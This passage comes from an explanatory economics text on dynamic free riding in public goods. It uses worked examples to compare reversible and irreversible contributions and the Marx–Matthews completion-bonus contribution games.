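A fall in effort from one year to the next is therefore little evidence of inefficiency. In the first year Ana's effort falls 17%, from 1.20 to 0.99, while the efficient effort falls 29%.

Comparing efforts on the same date is hardly better, because the stocks differ by then. After five years Ana works 0.58 and someone on the efficient path works 0.63, but the efficient pair have a garden of 8.3 and little left to do, while Ana and Ben's garden is only at 6.2. The useful comparison is with the efficient effort at the group's current stock. At 6.2 that effort is 1.01, so Ana is doing a little more than half of what she should.

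The same test also detects effort that is too high. In the best climate equilibrium, countries hold the carbon stock at 0.61 trillion tonnes, although the efficient plan would let it keep rising towards 1.0 trillion. They are cutting emissions more than is efficient at that stock, after cutting too little on the way there.

To apply the test while the stock is still growing, an observer has to know everyone's benefits and costs, the wear rate and the discount rate, and then solve the planner's problem. Once the stock is steady, the observer can simply multiply the marginal cost of effort by the sum of the discount and wear rates, and compare the result with the group's total yearly benefit from one more unit. At Ana and Ben's steady state, the first figure is 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the second is 2 × 0.12 = 0.24, so another unit would bring the pair three times what it costs to provide and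 maintain. On the efficient path, both figures settle at about 0.09.

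## Does it matter whether contributions can be taken back?

Ana and Ben could respond to a better garden only by working on it less. If Ben could also dig up the rose bushes and take them home, Ana would have even less reason to plant them. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2014), in *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments*, study public goods that nobody can draw down, and their 2012 paper compares these with goods that people can draw down. When people respond only to the size of the stock, they give less if withdrawals are possible. When people punish one another, the option to withdraw can lead them to give more, because the group can threaten a much harsher punishment.

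In the model, n people receive the same income every period and divide it between private consumption and a durable public good. A unit of the good always costs 1, so unlike Ana and Ben, the group saves nothing by building slowly. In the simplified version that Battaglini and colleagues tested in the laboratory, the good doesn't wear out, and a stock of g gives each person a benefit of α√g per period, where α measures how much people value the good. One more unit then adds α/(2√g) per period to each person's benefit.

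Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each have an income of 20 a period, with α = 4 and δ = 0.75. Another unit of the stock g is worth 2/√g a period to each of them, which is 1 when the stock is 4 and 0.25 when it is 64.

### Where the stock settles

A benefit of 2/√g in this and every later period is worth 8/√g today to one neighbour and 24/√g to all three together. Adding a unit costs 1, so the three gain from it until the stock reaches 576, the efficient steady state. Someone living alone would stop at 64, where 8/√g equals 1.

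| Steady state without decay | Formula | Three people | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | (αn/(2(1 − δ)))² | 576 | 1,600 |
| Irreversible contributions | (α/(2(1 − δ)))² | 64 | 64 |
| Reversible contributions | (αn/(2(n − δ)))² | 7.11 | 5.54 |

With reversible contributions, everyone aims for a stock of 7.11 and takes out anything above it. If Ana adds an extra unit, she enjoys it for one period. In the next period, the three players withdraw that unit and split it equally. Her third is worth δ/n today, or 0.25, so she will add the unit only if one period's benefit from it makes up the other 0.75. The one-period benefit of an extra unit falls to 0.75 at a stock of 7.11. With five players, she would get back a fifth, and the stock would settle at 5.54.

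No one withdraws anything in this equilibrium. The three players bring the stock to 7.11 in the first period and keep it there, because each expects the others to undo any further contribution. More patience raises this stock only slightly. It never exceeds 9, even as δ approaches 1 and the efficient stock grows without limit.

Now suppose nobody can take anything out, and the stock has settled at 30. If Ana adds a unit, Ben and Cal cannot respond by giving less, since they are already giving nothing. The unit stays for good and is worth 8/√30, or 1.46, to her alone. She would gain by adding it, so the stock cannot stay at 30, and the same argument rules out every stock below 64. Battaglini and colleagues describe irreversibility as a "commitment device" that binds other people and each person's own future self.

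If contributions can't be taken back, Ana no longer has to fear withdrawals, but she still ignores what her gift is worth to Ben and Cal. The group therefore builds only what one person would build alone, whether it has three members or five. Reversibility would not matter to a planner who maximised the group's total payoff, because the planner would never want to take back a unit.

If the three start with nothing, each one's discounted payoff is about 230 on the efficient path, 158 with irreversible contributions and 120 with reversible ones. It would be 80 if nobody ever contributed. Ruling out withdrawals therefore raises the group's gain from about 27% to about 52% of the maximum.

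Whether contributions to a good can be taken back often depends on how well a community can protect it. Battaglini and colleagues (2012) give the example of a forest from which people can carry off wood, and treat the ability to prevent this as varying from case to case. In their model, preventing people from taking wood also gives them a reason to plant trees.

Some goods are hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. The 2012 paper treats climate change as reversible because a country can always go back to a cheaper and dirtier technology. The laboratory paper lists the level of global warming among the irreversible cases. Both classifications are defensible, since a country can easily undo another's emission cuts but removing carbon from the air is hard.

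### Why the giving tapers off

With a joint income of 60 a period, the three neighbours could reach a stock of 64 in two periods. They don't, because a plan to go straight there would bring back the crowding out. If everyone always gave whatever was needed to reach 64, an extra unit from Ana today would lower the group's gifts tomorrow by a whole unit. Her incentives would then be the same as in the reversible case, and she would want to stop at 7.11.

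For the stock to keep growing, the others must cut back by less than a full unit when Ana gives one more. The 2012 paper derives the rule that achieves this. In the example, the three together give

½(8 − √g)²

in each period once the stock has reached 7.11. From a stock of zero they first contribute 21.3, and then 5.7, 3.9, 3.0 and so on. After ten periods the stock is about 44, and it approaches 64 without ever reaching it. The efficient group would contribute its whole income for nine periods and have all 576 units in the tenth.

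When contributions can't be taken back, dynamic crowding out fades as the stock grows. One more unit lowers the group's total contributions in the next period by about 0.37 at a stock of 21.3, by about 0.11 at 44, and not at all at 64. With reversible contributions, the reduction is a full unit once the stock is near 7.11.

At a stock of 36, another unit is worth 0.33 to its giver this period and 0.67 in the future, which together equal its cost. Everyone is therefore indifferent about how much to give, and the incentive to follow the rule is as weak as under Dockner and Nishimura's compensating rule.

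### Many equilibria

The 2012 paper shows that reversible contributions can produce a continuum of steady states when people give in a steady, predictable way. A stock of 7.11 is the worst of them. If the group withdraws only half of any extra unit, Ana expects more of her gift to survive, and the stock settles at 16. If the group withdraws almost nothing, the stock settles close to 64. Each expectation sustains itself, as with the curved rules in the garden, and the model doesn't determine which one the three neighbours will hold. The laboratory version gets the single figure of 7.11 by assuming that the value of adding to the stock falls strictly as the stock grows, which rules out the indifference that the better equilibria need.

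When nothing wears out, the best stock that reversible contributions can support is 64, the same stock that irreversible contributions lead to. Irreversibility removes the pessimistic expectations that would otherwise keep the group below 64, so the neighbours no longer have to coordinate on the best expectations.

Larger groups face a wider range of outcomes. If a tenth of the stock wears out each period, the stock can end up anywhere between about 6.7 and 53 with three people, and between about 4.6 and 60 with ten. Adding members can therefore reduce or increase free riding, depending on what members expect of one another.

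The 2012 paper proves that there are always reversible equilibria in which the stock overshoots its steady state, falls below it, and converges to it through smaller and smaller swings. These equilibria can settle at even lower levels than 7.11. When the stock is that small, another unit is so valuable that people will refrain from adding it only if they expect the others to respond by taking out more than that unit. Under further conditions, the stock never settles, and the group builds up and runs down the good in a permanent cycle. Assuming stock-based rules therefore still leaves many outcomes possible, though these results don't show that real groups behave this way.

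### What decay changes

*Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* reports that, for any level of decay, the highest steady state approaches the efficient one as people become more patient. The formulas in the table seem to contradict this. The irreversible stock is 1/n² of the efficient stock for any δ, so three people get a ninth of it and five get a twenty-fifth, however patient they are.

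The two results fit together once decay is positive. Let d be the share of the stock that wears out each period, and let r be the interest rate that corresponds to the discount factor, (1 − δ)/δ. With the square-root benefit, the best steady state is

((r + d)/(nr + d))²

times the efficient one. Without decay this is 1/n² at every interest rate. With any positive decay, it approaches 1 as the interest rate falls to zero. For three people with enough income to pay for upkeep, the shares are as follows.

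| Discount factor | No decay | 1% decay | 10% decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 11% | 12% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 12% | 24% |
| 0.99 | 11% | 25% | 71% |
| 0.999 | 11% | 72% | 96% |

Decay helps because the group shares the cost of upkeep. In the best equilibrium, the group maintains every unit that anyone adds. Ana pays the full price of a new unit, but she, Ben and Cal then each pay a third of the cost of replacing what wears out. Each also gets a third of the benefit, so upkeep gives them no reason to free ride. Only the original price does, because Ana pays all of it for a third of the benefit. If people are very patient, a price paid once matters little compared with upkeep that goes on forever, so the distortion almost disappears. If nothing wears out, there is no upkeep, and the original price is the whole cost.

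"Any level" of decay therefore has to mean any positive level, at least with this benefit function. In the 2014 paper's other limit, where decay vanishes while δ stays fixed, the irreversible steady states converge instead to the level that one person would build alone, which is still well below the efficient level.

Sharing upkeep requires Ben and Cal to give more after Ana has given more, since a larger stock needs more replacement. Contributions must therefore be complements across time. The 2012 paper proves that, in general, a group can settle above the level one person would build alone only if its members respond to a larger stock by giving more, at least near the steady state. With 10% decay and δ = 0.75, one person alone would build up to 38, so the three neighbours need complements to reach anything between 38 and 53. Below the one-person level, contributions can be substitutes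 throughout, as in Fershtman and Nitzan's model.

Decay also weakens the commitment that irreversibility provides. Ben and Cal cannot take out Ana's extra unit, but they can stop replacing what wears out and let the stock shrink. With δ = 0.75, the stock in the irreversible equilibrium that Battaglini and colleagues construct settles at 64 without decay, about 46 with 1% decay and about 20 with 10% decay. The last figure is about half of what one person would build alone.

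This equilibrium stays far below the efficient level even when people are very patient. With 10% decay and δ = 0.99, it settles at about 106, while the best steady state is about 2,160 and the efficient one about 3,030. The optimistic result about patient people concerns the best equilibrium, and with decay, irreversibility no longer guarantees that a group will reach that equilibrium.

Battaglini and colleagues point out in their slides on the model that a ban on withdrawals has almost no effect in the extreme case where the whole stock wears out every period, because nothing is left to withdraw.

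Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Irreversible Investment in Technology and the Dynamics of Public Good Provision*, find a similar pattern in politics. Power shifts at random between two parties, and the one in office can invest in technology that makes a public good cheaper to provide later. If the parties value the good to a similar degree, the technology stock has the same long-run pattern whether or not a party can undo past investment. Depreciation alone takes the stock below the level either party wants, so neither would sell any. If the parties disagree strongly, the one that cares less would like to sell off what the other built, so irreversibility matters. A ban on withdrawals therefore matters only when someone would want to reduce the stock faster than it depreciates.

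### When people can punish

So far, people have responded only to the size of the stock. If they can also respond to what others did, they can punish defectors by withdrawing contributions. Battaglini and colleagues show that with reversible contributions and enough patience, the group can sustain the efficient path, with everyone giving an equal share of the efficient contribution. If anyone deviates, the whole group switches permanently to the low-stock equilibrium, drawing the stock down to 7.11 in the example.

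Whether this works depends on how much a defector can take before the others respond. In the model, nobody can withdraw more than an equal share of the stock in one period. Suppose the three neighbours have built the stock up to 576 units and δ = 0.75. Each gets 116 a period by staying with the plan, which is worth 464 today. If Cal withdraws his third, 192 units, he gets a high payoff that period, a share of what is left when the others drain the stock, and about 31 a period from then on. Together these are worth about 477 today, so he would defect.

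Sticking to the plan becomes worthwhile when δ reaches about 0.8. At δ = 0.9, where the efficient stock is 3,600, staying with the plan is worth 2,600 and defecting is worth about 2,420. Battaglini and colleagues point out that other punishments might work for less patient people.

When contributions are irreversible, the harshest thing the others can do to a defector is stop giving. This is a much milder threat than draining the stock, because the defector keeps benefiting from what the group has already built. If everyone stops at a stock of 500, each person still gets about 109 a period forever, while draining the stock would have left them with 31. Battaglini and colleagues use a proof by Matthews to show that no discount factor below 1 makes the fully efficient path an equilibrium in this case.

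Whether reversible or irreversible goods do better therefore depends on how people behave. If people base their contributions only on the current stock, irreversible goods do better. If they reach the best equilibrium that punishments can support, and are patient enough, reversible goods do at least as well. Battaglini and colleagues ran their laboratory test partly because these predictions are opposite.

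Draining the stock after a defection is an equilibrium punishment, since nobody can gain by being the only one to refuse, but it relies on the group not reconsidering together. Every member would be better off if the group forgave the defection and returned to 116 a period than if it lived on 31. Stopping contributions is less destructive, which may make it easier to believe that people would do it.

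### When the future is uncertain

Irreversibility usually makes investors cautious when prices are uncertain, because they cannot get their money back if things go badly. This caution need not make free riding worse. In *Continuous-Time Public Good Contribution under Uncertainty*, Ferrari, Riedel and Steg calculate exactly how far a group's contributions fall short when the price of private consumption fluctuates randomly.

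Each person's enjoyment at any moment depends on private consumption raised to a power a, multiplied by the public good raised to a power b. At every date, the stock in equilibrium is

(a + b)/(na + b)

times the stock that a planner would choose. If people care equally about both goods, this is a half for three people and a third for five. The size of the price swings does not appear in the formula, and the ratio is the same if people can adjust their contributions freely in both directions.

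This is because the planner faces the same uncertainty as the group. Both build cautiously and add to the stock on the same dates, but in equilibrium the group adds less each time. Uncertainty can therefore greatly slow a project without widening the proportional gap between what the group builds and what the planner would build.

This does not contradict Battaglini and colleagues' finding that irreversibility matters. People in Ferrari, Riedel and Steg's model commit to their plans, so nobody fears that others will undo a contribution, and a commitment device would not help. The exact ratio also depends on the assumed form of preferences and prices. For more general preferences, Ferrari, Riedel and Steg show that identical people spend less on the public good in total than a planner would, but they could not prove that the stock is lower at every date.

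## What keeps people contributing in the Marx and Matthews model?

*Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (Marx and Matthews, 2000) shows that the threat to stop giving can be enough to get a project finished, even though it is milder than the threat to drain the stock. The threat works only if finishing the project brings a bonus, but the bonus can be very small.

### Paying in small instalments

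The idea of giving bit by bit is older than the model. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, and because both see this, neither wants to go first. Schelling proposes dividing the million into small consecutive gifts, so that "each can try the other's good faith for a small price" and neither ever has more than one instalment at risk. This can create something like a lasting relationship between people who will never deal with each other again.

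Charities seem to have known this for a long time. *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) mentions the March of Dimes, which collected money for polio research in transparent canisters, and the United Way, which uses "thermometers" to show how close a campaign is to its target.

Schelling's argument doesn't explain why anyone would make the last gift. Suppose two donors pay in ten instalments of $100,000. When the tenth falls due, there is no later gift to lose, so a purely self-interested donor keeps the money. Both donors foresee this, so they know that paying the ninth instalment can't affect the tenth, and they have no reason to pay the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first. Schelling was writing about trust, and real donors might still pay if each thought the other might be honourable. Marx and Matthews assume that everyone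 is self-interested and knows everyone else's costs and benefits, so in their model something other than trust has to secure the last gift.

### The model

Several people contribute to one project. Each can give any amount in any round, and the game may last a few rounds or go on forever. Nobody gets a refund. After each round everyone sees the total but not who gave what.

Like the railway that opens station by station, the project gives each person a return λ, below 1, on every unit contributed up to the completion point X*, plus a benefit jump b on reaching it. A finished project is therefore worth λX* + b to each person. Marx and Matthews focus on projects where this is less than X*, so nobody would fund the whole project alone, but where the combined benefits to everyone exceed X*. A unit costs the same however quickly people give, so a planner would have no reason to spread contributions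 over time.

Duffy and colleagues turned the model into a small game, which they also ran in a laboratory. Ana, Ben and Cal have six chips each, and a chip is worth 10 cents to the person who keeps it. Each chip in a group account pays 5 cents to each of the three. When the account reaches 12 chips, it pays each person a flat 70 cents, which is 10 cents more than 12 chips would pay at the ordinary rate. Measured in chips, λ is 0.5, b is 1 and X* is 12. The finished project costs 12 chips and is worth 7 to each person, or 21 to the group.

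### If there is only one round

Suppose first that everyone gives once, at the same time. As in the one-round fund, a gift of g that leaves the project unfinished costs its giver a net (1 − λ)g. A gift that finishes the project also brings the jump, so it is worth making only if (1 − λ)g is no more than b, which means

g ≤ b/(1 − λ).

In the chip game the limit is 1/0.5, or 2 chips, so three people can raise at most 6 chips in one round. The project needs 12, so no one's gift can finish it, and everyone gives nothing and leaves with 60 cents. If the project needed only 6 chips, there would be two equilibria, one in which each person gives 2 chips and one in which nobody gives.

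### The threat to stop

Suppose the game now lasts four rounds and the plan is for each person to give one chip per round. All three follow the grim strategy and judge from the total whether anyone has departed from the plan.

If Ana skips a chip, she keeps the chip but loses the half-chip it would have returned to her, so she gains (1 − λ)g, or half a chip. But she loses her gains from every later round. In each one, the three players would have put in 3 chips, worth 1.5 to her, and 1 of those chips would have been hers, for a net gain of half a chip. She also loses the jump in benefit when the project is completed.

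| Ana stops giving in | Chips in the account | Account pays Ana | Ana's own chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | 10 cents | 60 cents | 70 cents |
| Round 2 | 5 | 25 cents | 50 cents | 75 cents |
| Round 3 | 8 | 40 cents | 40 cents | 80 cents |
| Round 4 | 11 | 55 cents | 30 cents | 85 cents |
| Never | 12 | 70 cents | 20 cents | 90 cents |

Ana always loses money by stopping, but the loss falls from 20 cents in the first round to 5 cents in the last. Matthews (2011), in *Achievable Outcomes of Dynamic Contribution Games*, gives the general reason. Players can punish someone who stops by withholding future gifts, but they can't take back past ones, so the threat weakens as the stock grows. In the last round there are no later gifts to withhold, and only the jump in benefit at completion keeps Ana giving.

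For any plan, the condition that deters someone from giving too little is

(1 − λ)g ≤ Σ δᵏ(λGₖ − gₖ) + δᴷb.

Here g is the person's gift now, gₖ is that person's planned gift k rounds from now, Gₖ is everyone's total gift in that round, and K is the number of rounds until completion. The sum covers all later rounds. The left side is the net cost of today's gift, and the right side is the value of what the person would lose by not making it. In the final round the sum is empty and K is zero, so the condition becomes the one-round limit, g ≤ b/(1 − λ).

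The chip plan satisfies this condition even for quite impatient people. It holds whenever δ is at least about 0.47.

### Finishing too early

The plan can also fail if somebody gives too much. Suppose the project is one chip short, chips are divisible, and the plan is for each person to give a third of a chip after some rounds of waiting. In that round, Ana will get the jump of 1 plus half a chip in ordinary benefit and give a third of a chip, so the plan will be worth about 1.17 chips to her then. If she gives the whole chip now, she gets a net 0.5 immediately. At δ = 0.9, she will wait at most eight rounds for the others.

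So the plan must satisfy a second condition. Let R be the amount the project still needs in a given round after the others make their planned gifts. A person who supplied all of it would gain b − (1 − λ)R, and this must not exceed the value of keeping to the plan. If people do not discount, the condition always holds, because finishing early means paying for what others were about to give. The condition matters when people are impatient and the plan leaves a small amount unfunded for a long time.

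Marx and Matthews prove that a sequence of gifts can be the outcome of an ordinary (Nash) equilibrium exactly when it satisfies both conditions for every person in every round up to completion. Looking only at the grim strategy is enough to find all the possible outcomes because Ben and Cal can do nothing worse to Ana than stop giving, so if any threat could keep her giving, this one could. The threat works even though people see only the total, because when the others keep to the plan, Ana cannot give less without making the total smaller.

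### How much a plan can ask for

The first condition sets the largest gifts a plan can require, which can be found by working backwards from the last round. Suppose nobody discounts and all three players give the same amount. In the last round, each will give at most 2 chips. If each is to give 2 in the last round, each will give up to 4 in the round before, because they have more to lose. In the round before that, the limit is 8. The three can therefore fund a project of up to 6 chips in one round, 18 in two and 42 in three. If chips were divisible and the players had enough of them, they could fund a project of 1,000 chips in eight rounds.

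So the 12-chip project doesn't need four rounds. Duffy and colleagues list other plans that work, including ones where each player gives 2 chips in two successive rounds, or 3 and then 1. Giving 1 and then 3 would fail, because nobody will contribute 3 chips for the jump in payoff at the end.

These plans differ in how much money each person risks. If Ana gives her first chip and the others give nothing, she can stop after losing 5 cents, while the plan would bring her 30 cents if everyone followed it. Under the plan that begins with 3 chips each, she would lose 15 cents. Both plans are equilibria, but the slower one lets her risk less money to find out whether the others will contribute, which was Schelling's point.

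The jump can be tiny if there are enough rounds. With divisible chips, a jump worth one cent to each person would be enough to finish the 12-chip project in five rounds, and a jump worth a hundredth of a cent would be enough in eleven. I would not expect a hundredth of a cent to sustain a real fund drive, since a donor might stop giving on the mere suspicion that somebody else won't contribute. In the game with whole chips, Duffy and colleagues calculate that the jump has to be worth at least 5 cents, because the last chip costs 10 cents and returns 5. If the jump were worth more than 20 cents, people could finish the project in a single round.

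Giving too much at the start can also ruin a plan. Suppose Ben and Cal each put in 4 chips in the first round and expect Ana to give the remaining 4 afterwards. Ana would get 90 cents by contributing, but 100 cents, including 40 from the account, by keeping her chips. Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, base a general account of gradual giving on this effect. In their contribution game, as Duffy and colleagues describe it, two people take turns either adding to the project or ending it. Every gift raises what the other person gets by ending it there, which limits how much anyone will give at one time. Their game also needs a completion bonus, since without one nobody makes the last gift.

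A plan cannot share the cost too unevenly, either. Nobody will give more than 7 chips in total, because that is what the finished project is worth to each person. The limit is lower if the others give early. If Ben and Cal put in one chip each in the first round, Ana can already enjoy those two chips for nothing, and she will not follow a plan that asks her for more than 6 chips in all. (She would need to have more than 6 for this to matter.)

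Matthews finds a further limit on what subgroups will contribute. His version has no jump, and each addition to the stock is worth less than the one before. In his three-person example, the efficient stock is about 0.73, while two people acting only for themselves would want about 0.41. If a plan makes these two pay for all 0.73, each might still be better off than with no project. But once the stock passes 0.41, every further gift makes the two jointly worse off, so at some point at least one of them, depending on the path, would do better to stop. Matthews proves that no equilibrium can carry out such a plan, however patient people are.

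### When nobody gives

A group that meets these conditions can still end up giving nothing. If Ana expects Ben and Cal to give nothing whatever happens, she loses money on anything she gives, and she would not pay for the whole project alone. The same is true of Ben and Cal. Giving nothing is therefore a Nash equilibrium outcome for any number of rounds and any jump that leaves the project too expensive for one person. Everyone prefers the outcomes in which the project gets finished, but Duffy and colleagues note that the theory does not determine which kind of equilibrium a group will play. In their laboratory experiment, groups gave more over four rounds than in one, but they also did so without the jump, which the theory does not predict.

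Without the jump, the theory predicts that nobody gives in a drive with a deadline. Suppose the account pays 60 cents for 12 chips instead of 70. Keeping to the plan of one chip per round now brings Ana 80 cents, while stopping in the last round still brings her 85. Nobody gives in the last round, so the third round becomes the last in which anyone might give, and the same reasoning applies there. Giving unravels back to the first round, which is the gap in Schelling's argument. Everyone leaves with 60 cents, although all three would have had 80 if they had kept giving.

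If the drive has no deadline, there need not be a last round, and people can give something even without a jump in benefits at completion, but they can't finish the project. Whoever gave on the completion date would lose money on the gift and have no later gifts from others to lose by withholding it, so they would keep the money. Gifts must therefore get smaller and smaller, with part of the required total always left to give.

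For example, take the 12-chip project with no jump, divisible chips and δ = 0.9. Suppose each person owes 4 chips and gives four ninths of what they still owe in every round. Each gives about 1.8 chips in the first round, 1.0 in the second and 0.5 in the third. In every round, the value of future gifts exactly covers the net cost of today's gift, so nobody gains by stopping. After ten rounds the project is about 0.03 chips short, and it never quite reaches 12. With no jump this hardly matters, since 11.97 chips are worth almost as much as 12.

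### Would people really stop?

A Nash equilibrium requires that nobody wants to depart from the plan if the others would carry out their threats, but not that the others would want to carry them out. In the first three rounds of the chip game, the players would be willing to do so. For example, if Ana skips a chip in the third round, the account holds 8 chips and lacks 4. Nobody will contribute more than 2 to finish it, so each player does best to stop if they expect the others to stop.

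The threat is much less convincing near completion. Suppose the game has a fifth round, with the same plan of one chip each in the first four. Ana skips her fourth chip, leaving the account at 11. Ben and Cal have promised never to give again, but either of them could now give one chip and get back 1.5, made up of half a chip in ordinary benefit and the jump of 1. All three giving nothing is therefore no longer an equilibrium. If Ana can count on Ben to fill the gap, intertemporal free riding leaves her with 100 cents instead of 90.

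Marx and Matthews deal with this by using perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires each person's plan to be a best reply after every history, given reasonable beliefs about what they have not seen. Ben sees that the total is one chip short and knows that he gave his own, so he concludes that Ana or Cal held back. Cal reasons the same way. Suppose everyone expects whoever held back to make up the difference. Ben and Cal both keep their chips in the fifth round, since they expect somebody else to finish. Ana knows that she held back, so she knows that nobody else will finish. Finishing is worth a chip to her, so she gives it. She ends up with 90 cents, the same as if she had given on time, and if she discounts at all, the delay leaves her slightly worse off.

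Ben and Cal never need to find out who held back. The rule works because the person responsible is the only one who knows.

The same belief also stops people from contributing a little to tempt others to finish the project. Suppose the project is 4 chips short after someone has stopped, and Ben considers adding 2 so that one of the others will find it worthwhile to add the rest. Because the others expected him to give nothing, they would respond by waiting for him to finish. He would have to contribute all 4 chips himself, which is more than the jump is worth to him.

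This is why it matters that people value the project alike. The person who held back must be willing to finish whenever anyone else would be. Suppose the jump is worth 2.5 chips to Ben but only 1 to Ana and Cal. Ben would then pay up to 5 chips to finish alone, while Ana and Cal would each pay only up to 2. If Ana skips her chip in the third round, the account is 4 chips short, which is more than she can be expected to supply. If Ben thinks the others have really stopped, he will pay the rest himself, and Ana finishes with 110 cents. The simple threat fails, and the group would need a more complicated arrangement to keep her giving. This problem cannot arise when people have the same limit, b/(1 − λ), and every outcome that a Nash equilibrium can support can then also be supported by a believable one.

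Matthews describes an earlier result by Compte and Jehiel that shows how much such differences can matter. Two people take turns contributing to a project that is worth nothing until it is finished, and one of them values it more. If they don't discount, any division of the cost that leaves neither worse off can be an equilibrium outcome, but with even slight discounting there is only one. The person who values the project more pays as much as it is worth to them, and the other pays the rest. If the project costs 12 and is worth 7 to one person and 8 to the other, the first gives 4 and the second gives 8. The second person would like to hold out for a larger contribution, but once the remainder is worth paying, they would lose more by waiting two more turns than they could gain.

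The belief rule creates another weakness because it assumes that whoever held back knows it. If someone miscounts the chips or a cheque goes missing in the post, all three think they have done their part and wait for somebody else to make up the difference, so a project that lacks one chip stays unfinished. The model avoids this because everyone sees the total exactly and nobody makes mistakes.

### Why the answer differs from Fershtman and Nitzan's

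In the garden example, which follows *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, Ben eventually gives half a unit more if Ana gives one unit less, so contributions are substitutes across time. In the four-round chip game they are complements, because Ben and Cal together withhold 6 chips if Ana skips her first one.

Part of the difference from the garden comes from the benefits. In the Marx and Matthews model, a unit is worth the same to Ben however much has already been contributed, so he has no reason to replace a chip that Ana withholds. The exception is near the end, when one person can contribute enough to complete the project and trigger the jump in benefits.

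The strategies also differ in how people respond to a shortfall. Ben's rule in the garden is smooth, so a small shortfall leads to a small reaction. Under the grim strategy, people compare the total with the plan and stop giving if there is any difference.

A threat based only on the total stock works until somebody would gain by finishing alone. The planned totals are 3, 6, 9 and 12, so a total of 5 shows that something went wrong. But at 11 chips, the rule has to specify who contributes the last one, and it can't assign that chip to whoever held back, because the stock is the same whoever it was. If the rule assigns it to Cal, Ana can safely hold back and leave Cal to contribute it.

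## How close can the Marx and Matthews equilibria come to the efficient path?

The group would want a project finished in one round, but the threat to stop giving can only get it finished more slowly. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal play the chip game again with divisible chips, and the completion point X* is 42 chips instead of 12. The private return λ is still 0.5 and the benefit jump b is still 1. Each chip brings the group 1.5 chips as soon as someone gives it, and fast giving costs no more than slow giving, so the three would do best to give 14 chips each in the first round. Each would get 22 chips from the finished project, a gain of 8.

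That path is not an equilibrium. If Ben and Cal each give 14 chips and Ana gives nothing, she gets 14 from their gifts, which beats a gain of 8, and they have no later gifts to withhold from her. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, show that the same difficulty arises whenever two people can increase their cooperation but never reduce it. If they could reduce it, patient people could cooperate fully from the start, because each could stop cooperating after a betrayal. When they can punish only by withholding future increases, they have to keep some in reserve.

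An equilibrium that completes the 42-chip project therefore takes several rounds. Delay is its only loss, since the group still completes the same project with the same 42 chips. In Ana and Ben's garden, by contrast, the stock grew too slowly and also stopped too low.

### Working back from completion

Without discounting, a plan can require at most 8, 4 and 2 chips from each player in its last three rounds. These add up to exactly 14, so the three players can finish in three rounds. Since nobody minds waiting, each gains the full 8.

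Now suppose that δ = 0.75. In the last round, each person can still give 2 chips. That round is worth 2 to each person, or 1.5 when discounted to the round before. A person who skips a gift saves half of it but loses this 1.5, so each will give as many as 3 chips in the next-to-last round. The last two rounds together are worth 3 to each person, or 2.25 when discounted one round, which allows gifts of 4.5 in the round before them. One round earlier, the limit is 6.75.

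The last three rounds can now raise only 9.5 chips from each person, so the group needs a fourth round. A plan of 4.5, 4.5, 3 and 2 chips completes the project and gives each person a gain of about 5.6, or 70% of the efficient gain.

The group can do somewhat better than this plan by moving some giving from later rounds to earlier ones, where it produces benefits sooner. This is possible because each person would be willing to give up to 6.75 chips in the first round. The best plan with equal shares calls for contributions of about 5.92, 3.95, 2.63 and 1.51 chips. It leaves everyone just willing to give in each of the first three rounds, and each person gains 5.9, or 74% of the efficient gain.

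### Why the gifts shrink

Gifts fall by about three quarters between the first round of this plan and the last. The value of the remaining rounds to each person limits how much they will give, and that value falls as the project nears completion. The rounds after the first are worth 2.96 to Ana today, just enough to offset the 2.96 she could save by keeping her 5.92 chips. Two rounds later, the remaining rounds are worth 1.32 to her, and she will give only 2.63 chips.

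This decline differs from dynamic crowding out because the size of the stock does not cause it. Suppose the project needed 84 chips instead of 42, with everything else unchanged. The best plan with equal shares would then start with gifts of about 10.5, and each person would give 7.0 when the account held 31 chips. In the 42-chip project, each person gives 2.6 when the account holds about 30. The stock is nearly the same, but each person has more future gifts to lose in the larger project.

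### Projects without a jump

For projects without a jump, Marx and Matthews construct the kind of equilibrium seen in the 12-chip example, in which everyone gives a fixed share of what they still owe in every round. The size of the share follows from comparing two rounds. If Ana skips a gift of g, she saves (1 − λ)g. If she gives it, she will be in the same position next round, where she could at worst keep her chips and enjoy the others' gifts. If each person's next gift is g′, that is worth (n − 1)λg′ to her then, and δ(n − 1)λg′ now. The largest gifts make the two amounts equal, so

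g′/g = (1 − λ)/(δ(n − 1)λ).

For the three players with δ = 0.75, the ratio is two thirds. Each player gives a third of what they still owe in each round, starting with 4.67 of their 14 chips, then 3.11, then 2.07. After four rounds, when the group with a jump has finished, the group without one still lacks about a fifth of the chips.

The same formula shows how patient people have to be. Gifts must shrink if their sum is to stay within a finite project, so δ has to exceed

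(1 − λ)/((n − 1)λ),

which is 0.5 here. At or below this critical discount factor, each gift would have to come with the promise of one at least as large in the next round, and the group would run out of project. Lockwood and Thomas prove for two people without a jump that nobody then gives anything in any equilibrium. Above the critical value, they prove that Marx and Matthews's path is the best equilibrium at every discount factor, not just when people are very patient. They add that their main results carry over to larger groups.

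Lockwood and Thomas also describe other equilibria of the same kind that start with smaller gifts and converge to a lower total. At δ = 0.75, if the three players begin with 2 chips each and then cut their gifts by a third each round, the account approaches 18 chips instead of 42. The first gift cannot be much larger than 4.67 chips. If the players began with 5 chips each, later gifts would have to bring the total to 45 to keep everyone giving, but chips beyond the 42nd are worth nothing.

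The share of the possible gain that the best path loses also has a simple formula. Let r be the interest rate for one round, (1 − δ)/δ. The loss is

r × (1 − λ)/(nλ − 1).

For the three players the fraction equals 1, so the lost share is the interest rate. They lose a third of the possible gain at δ = 0.75, a ninth at 0.9 and about a hundredth at 0.99.

| Discount factor | Equal gifts, with the jump | Equal gifts, no jump | Taking turns, no jump |
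|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 74% | 67% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 89% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The percentages are shares of what the group would gain by finishing at once. The last column is for a different kind of equilibrium, described below.

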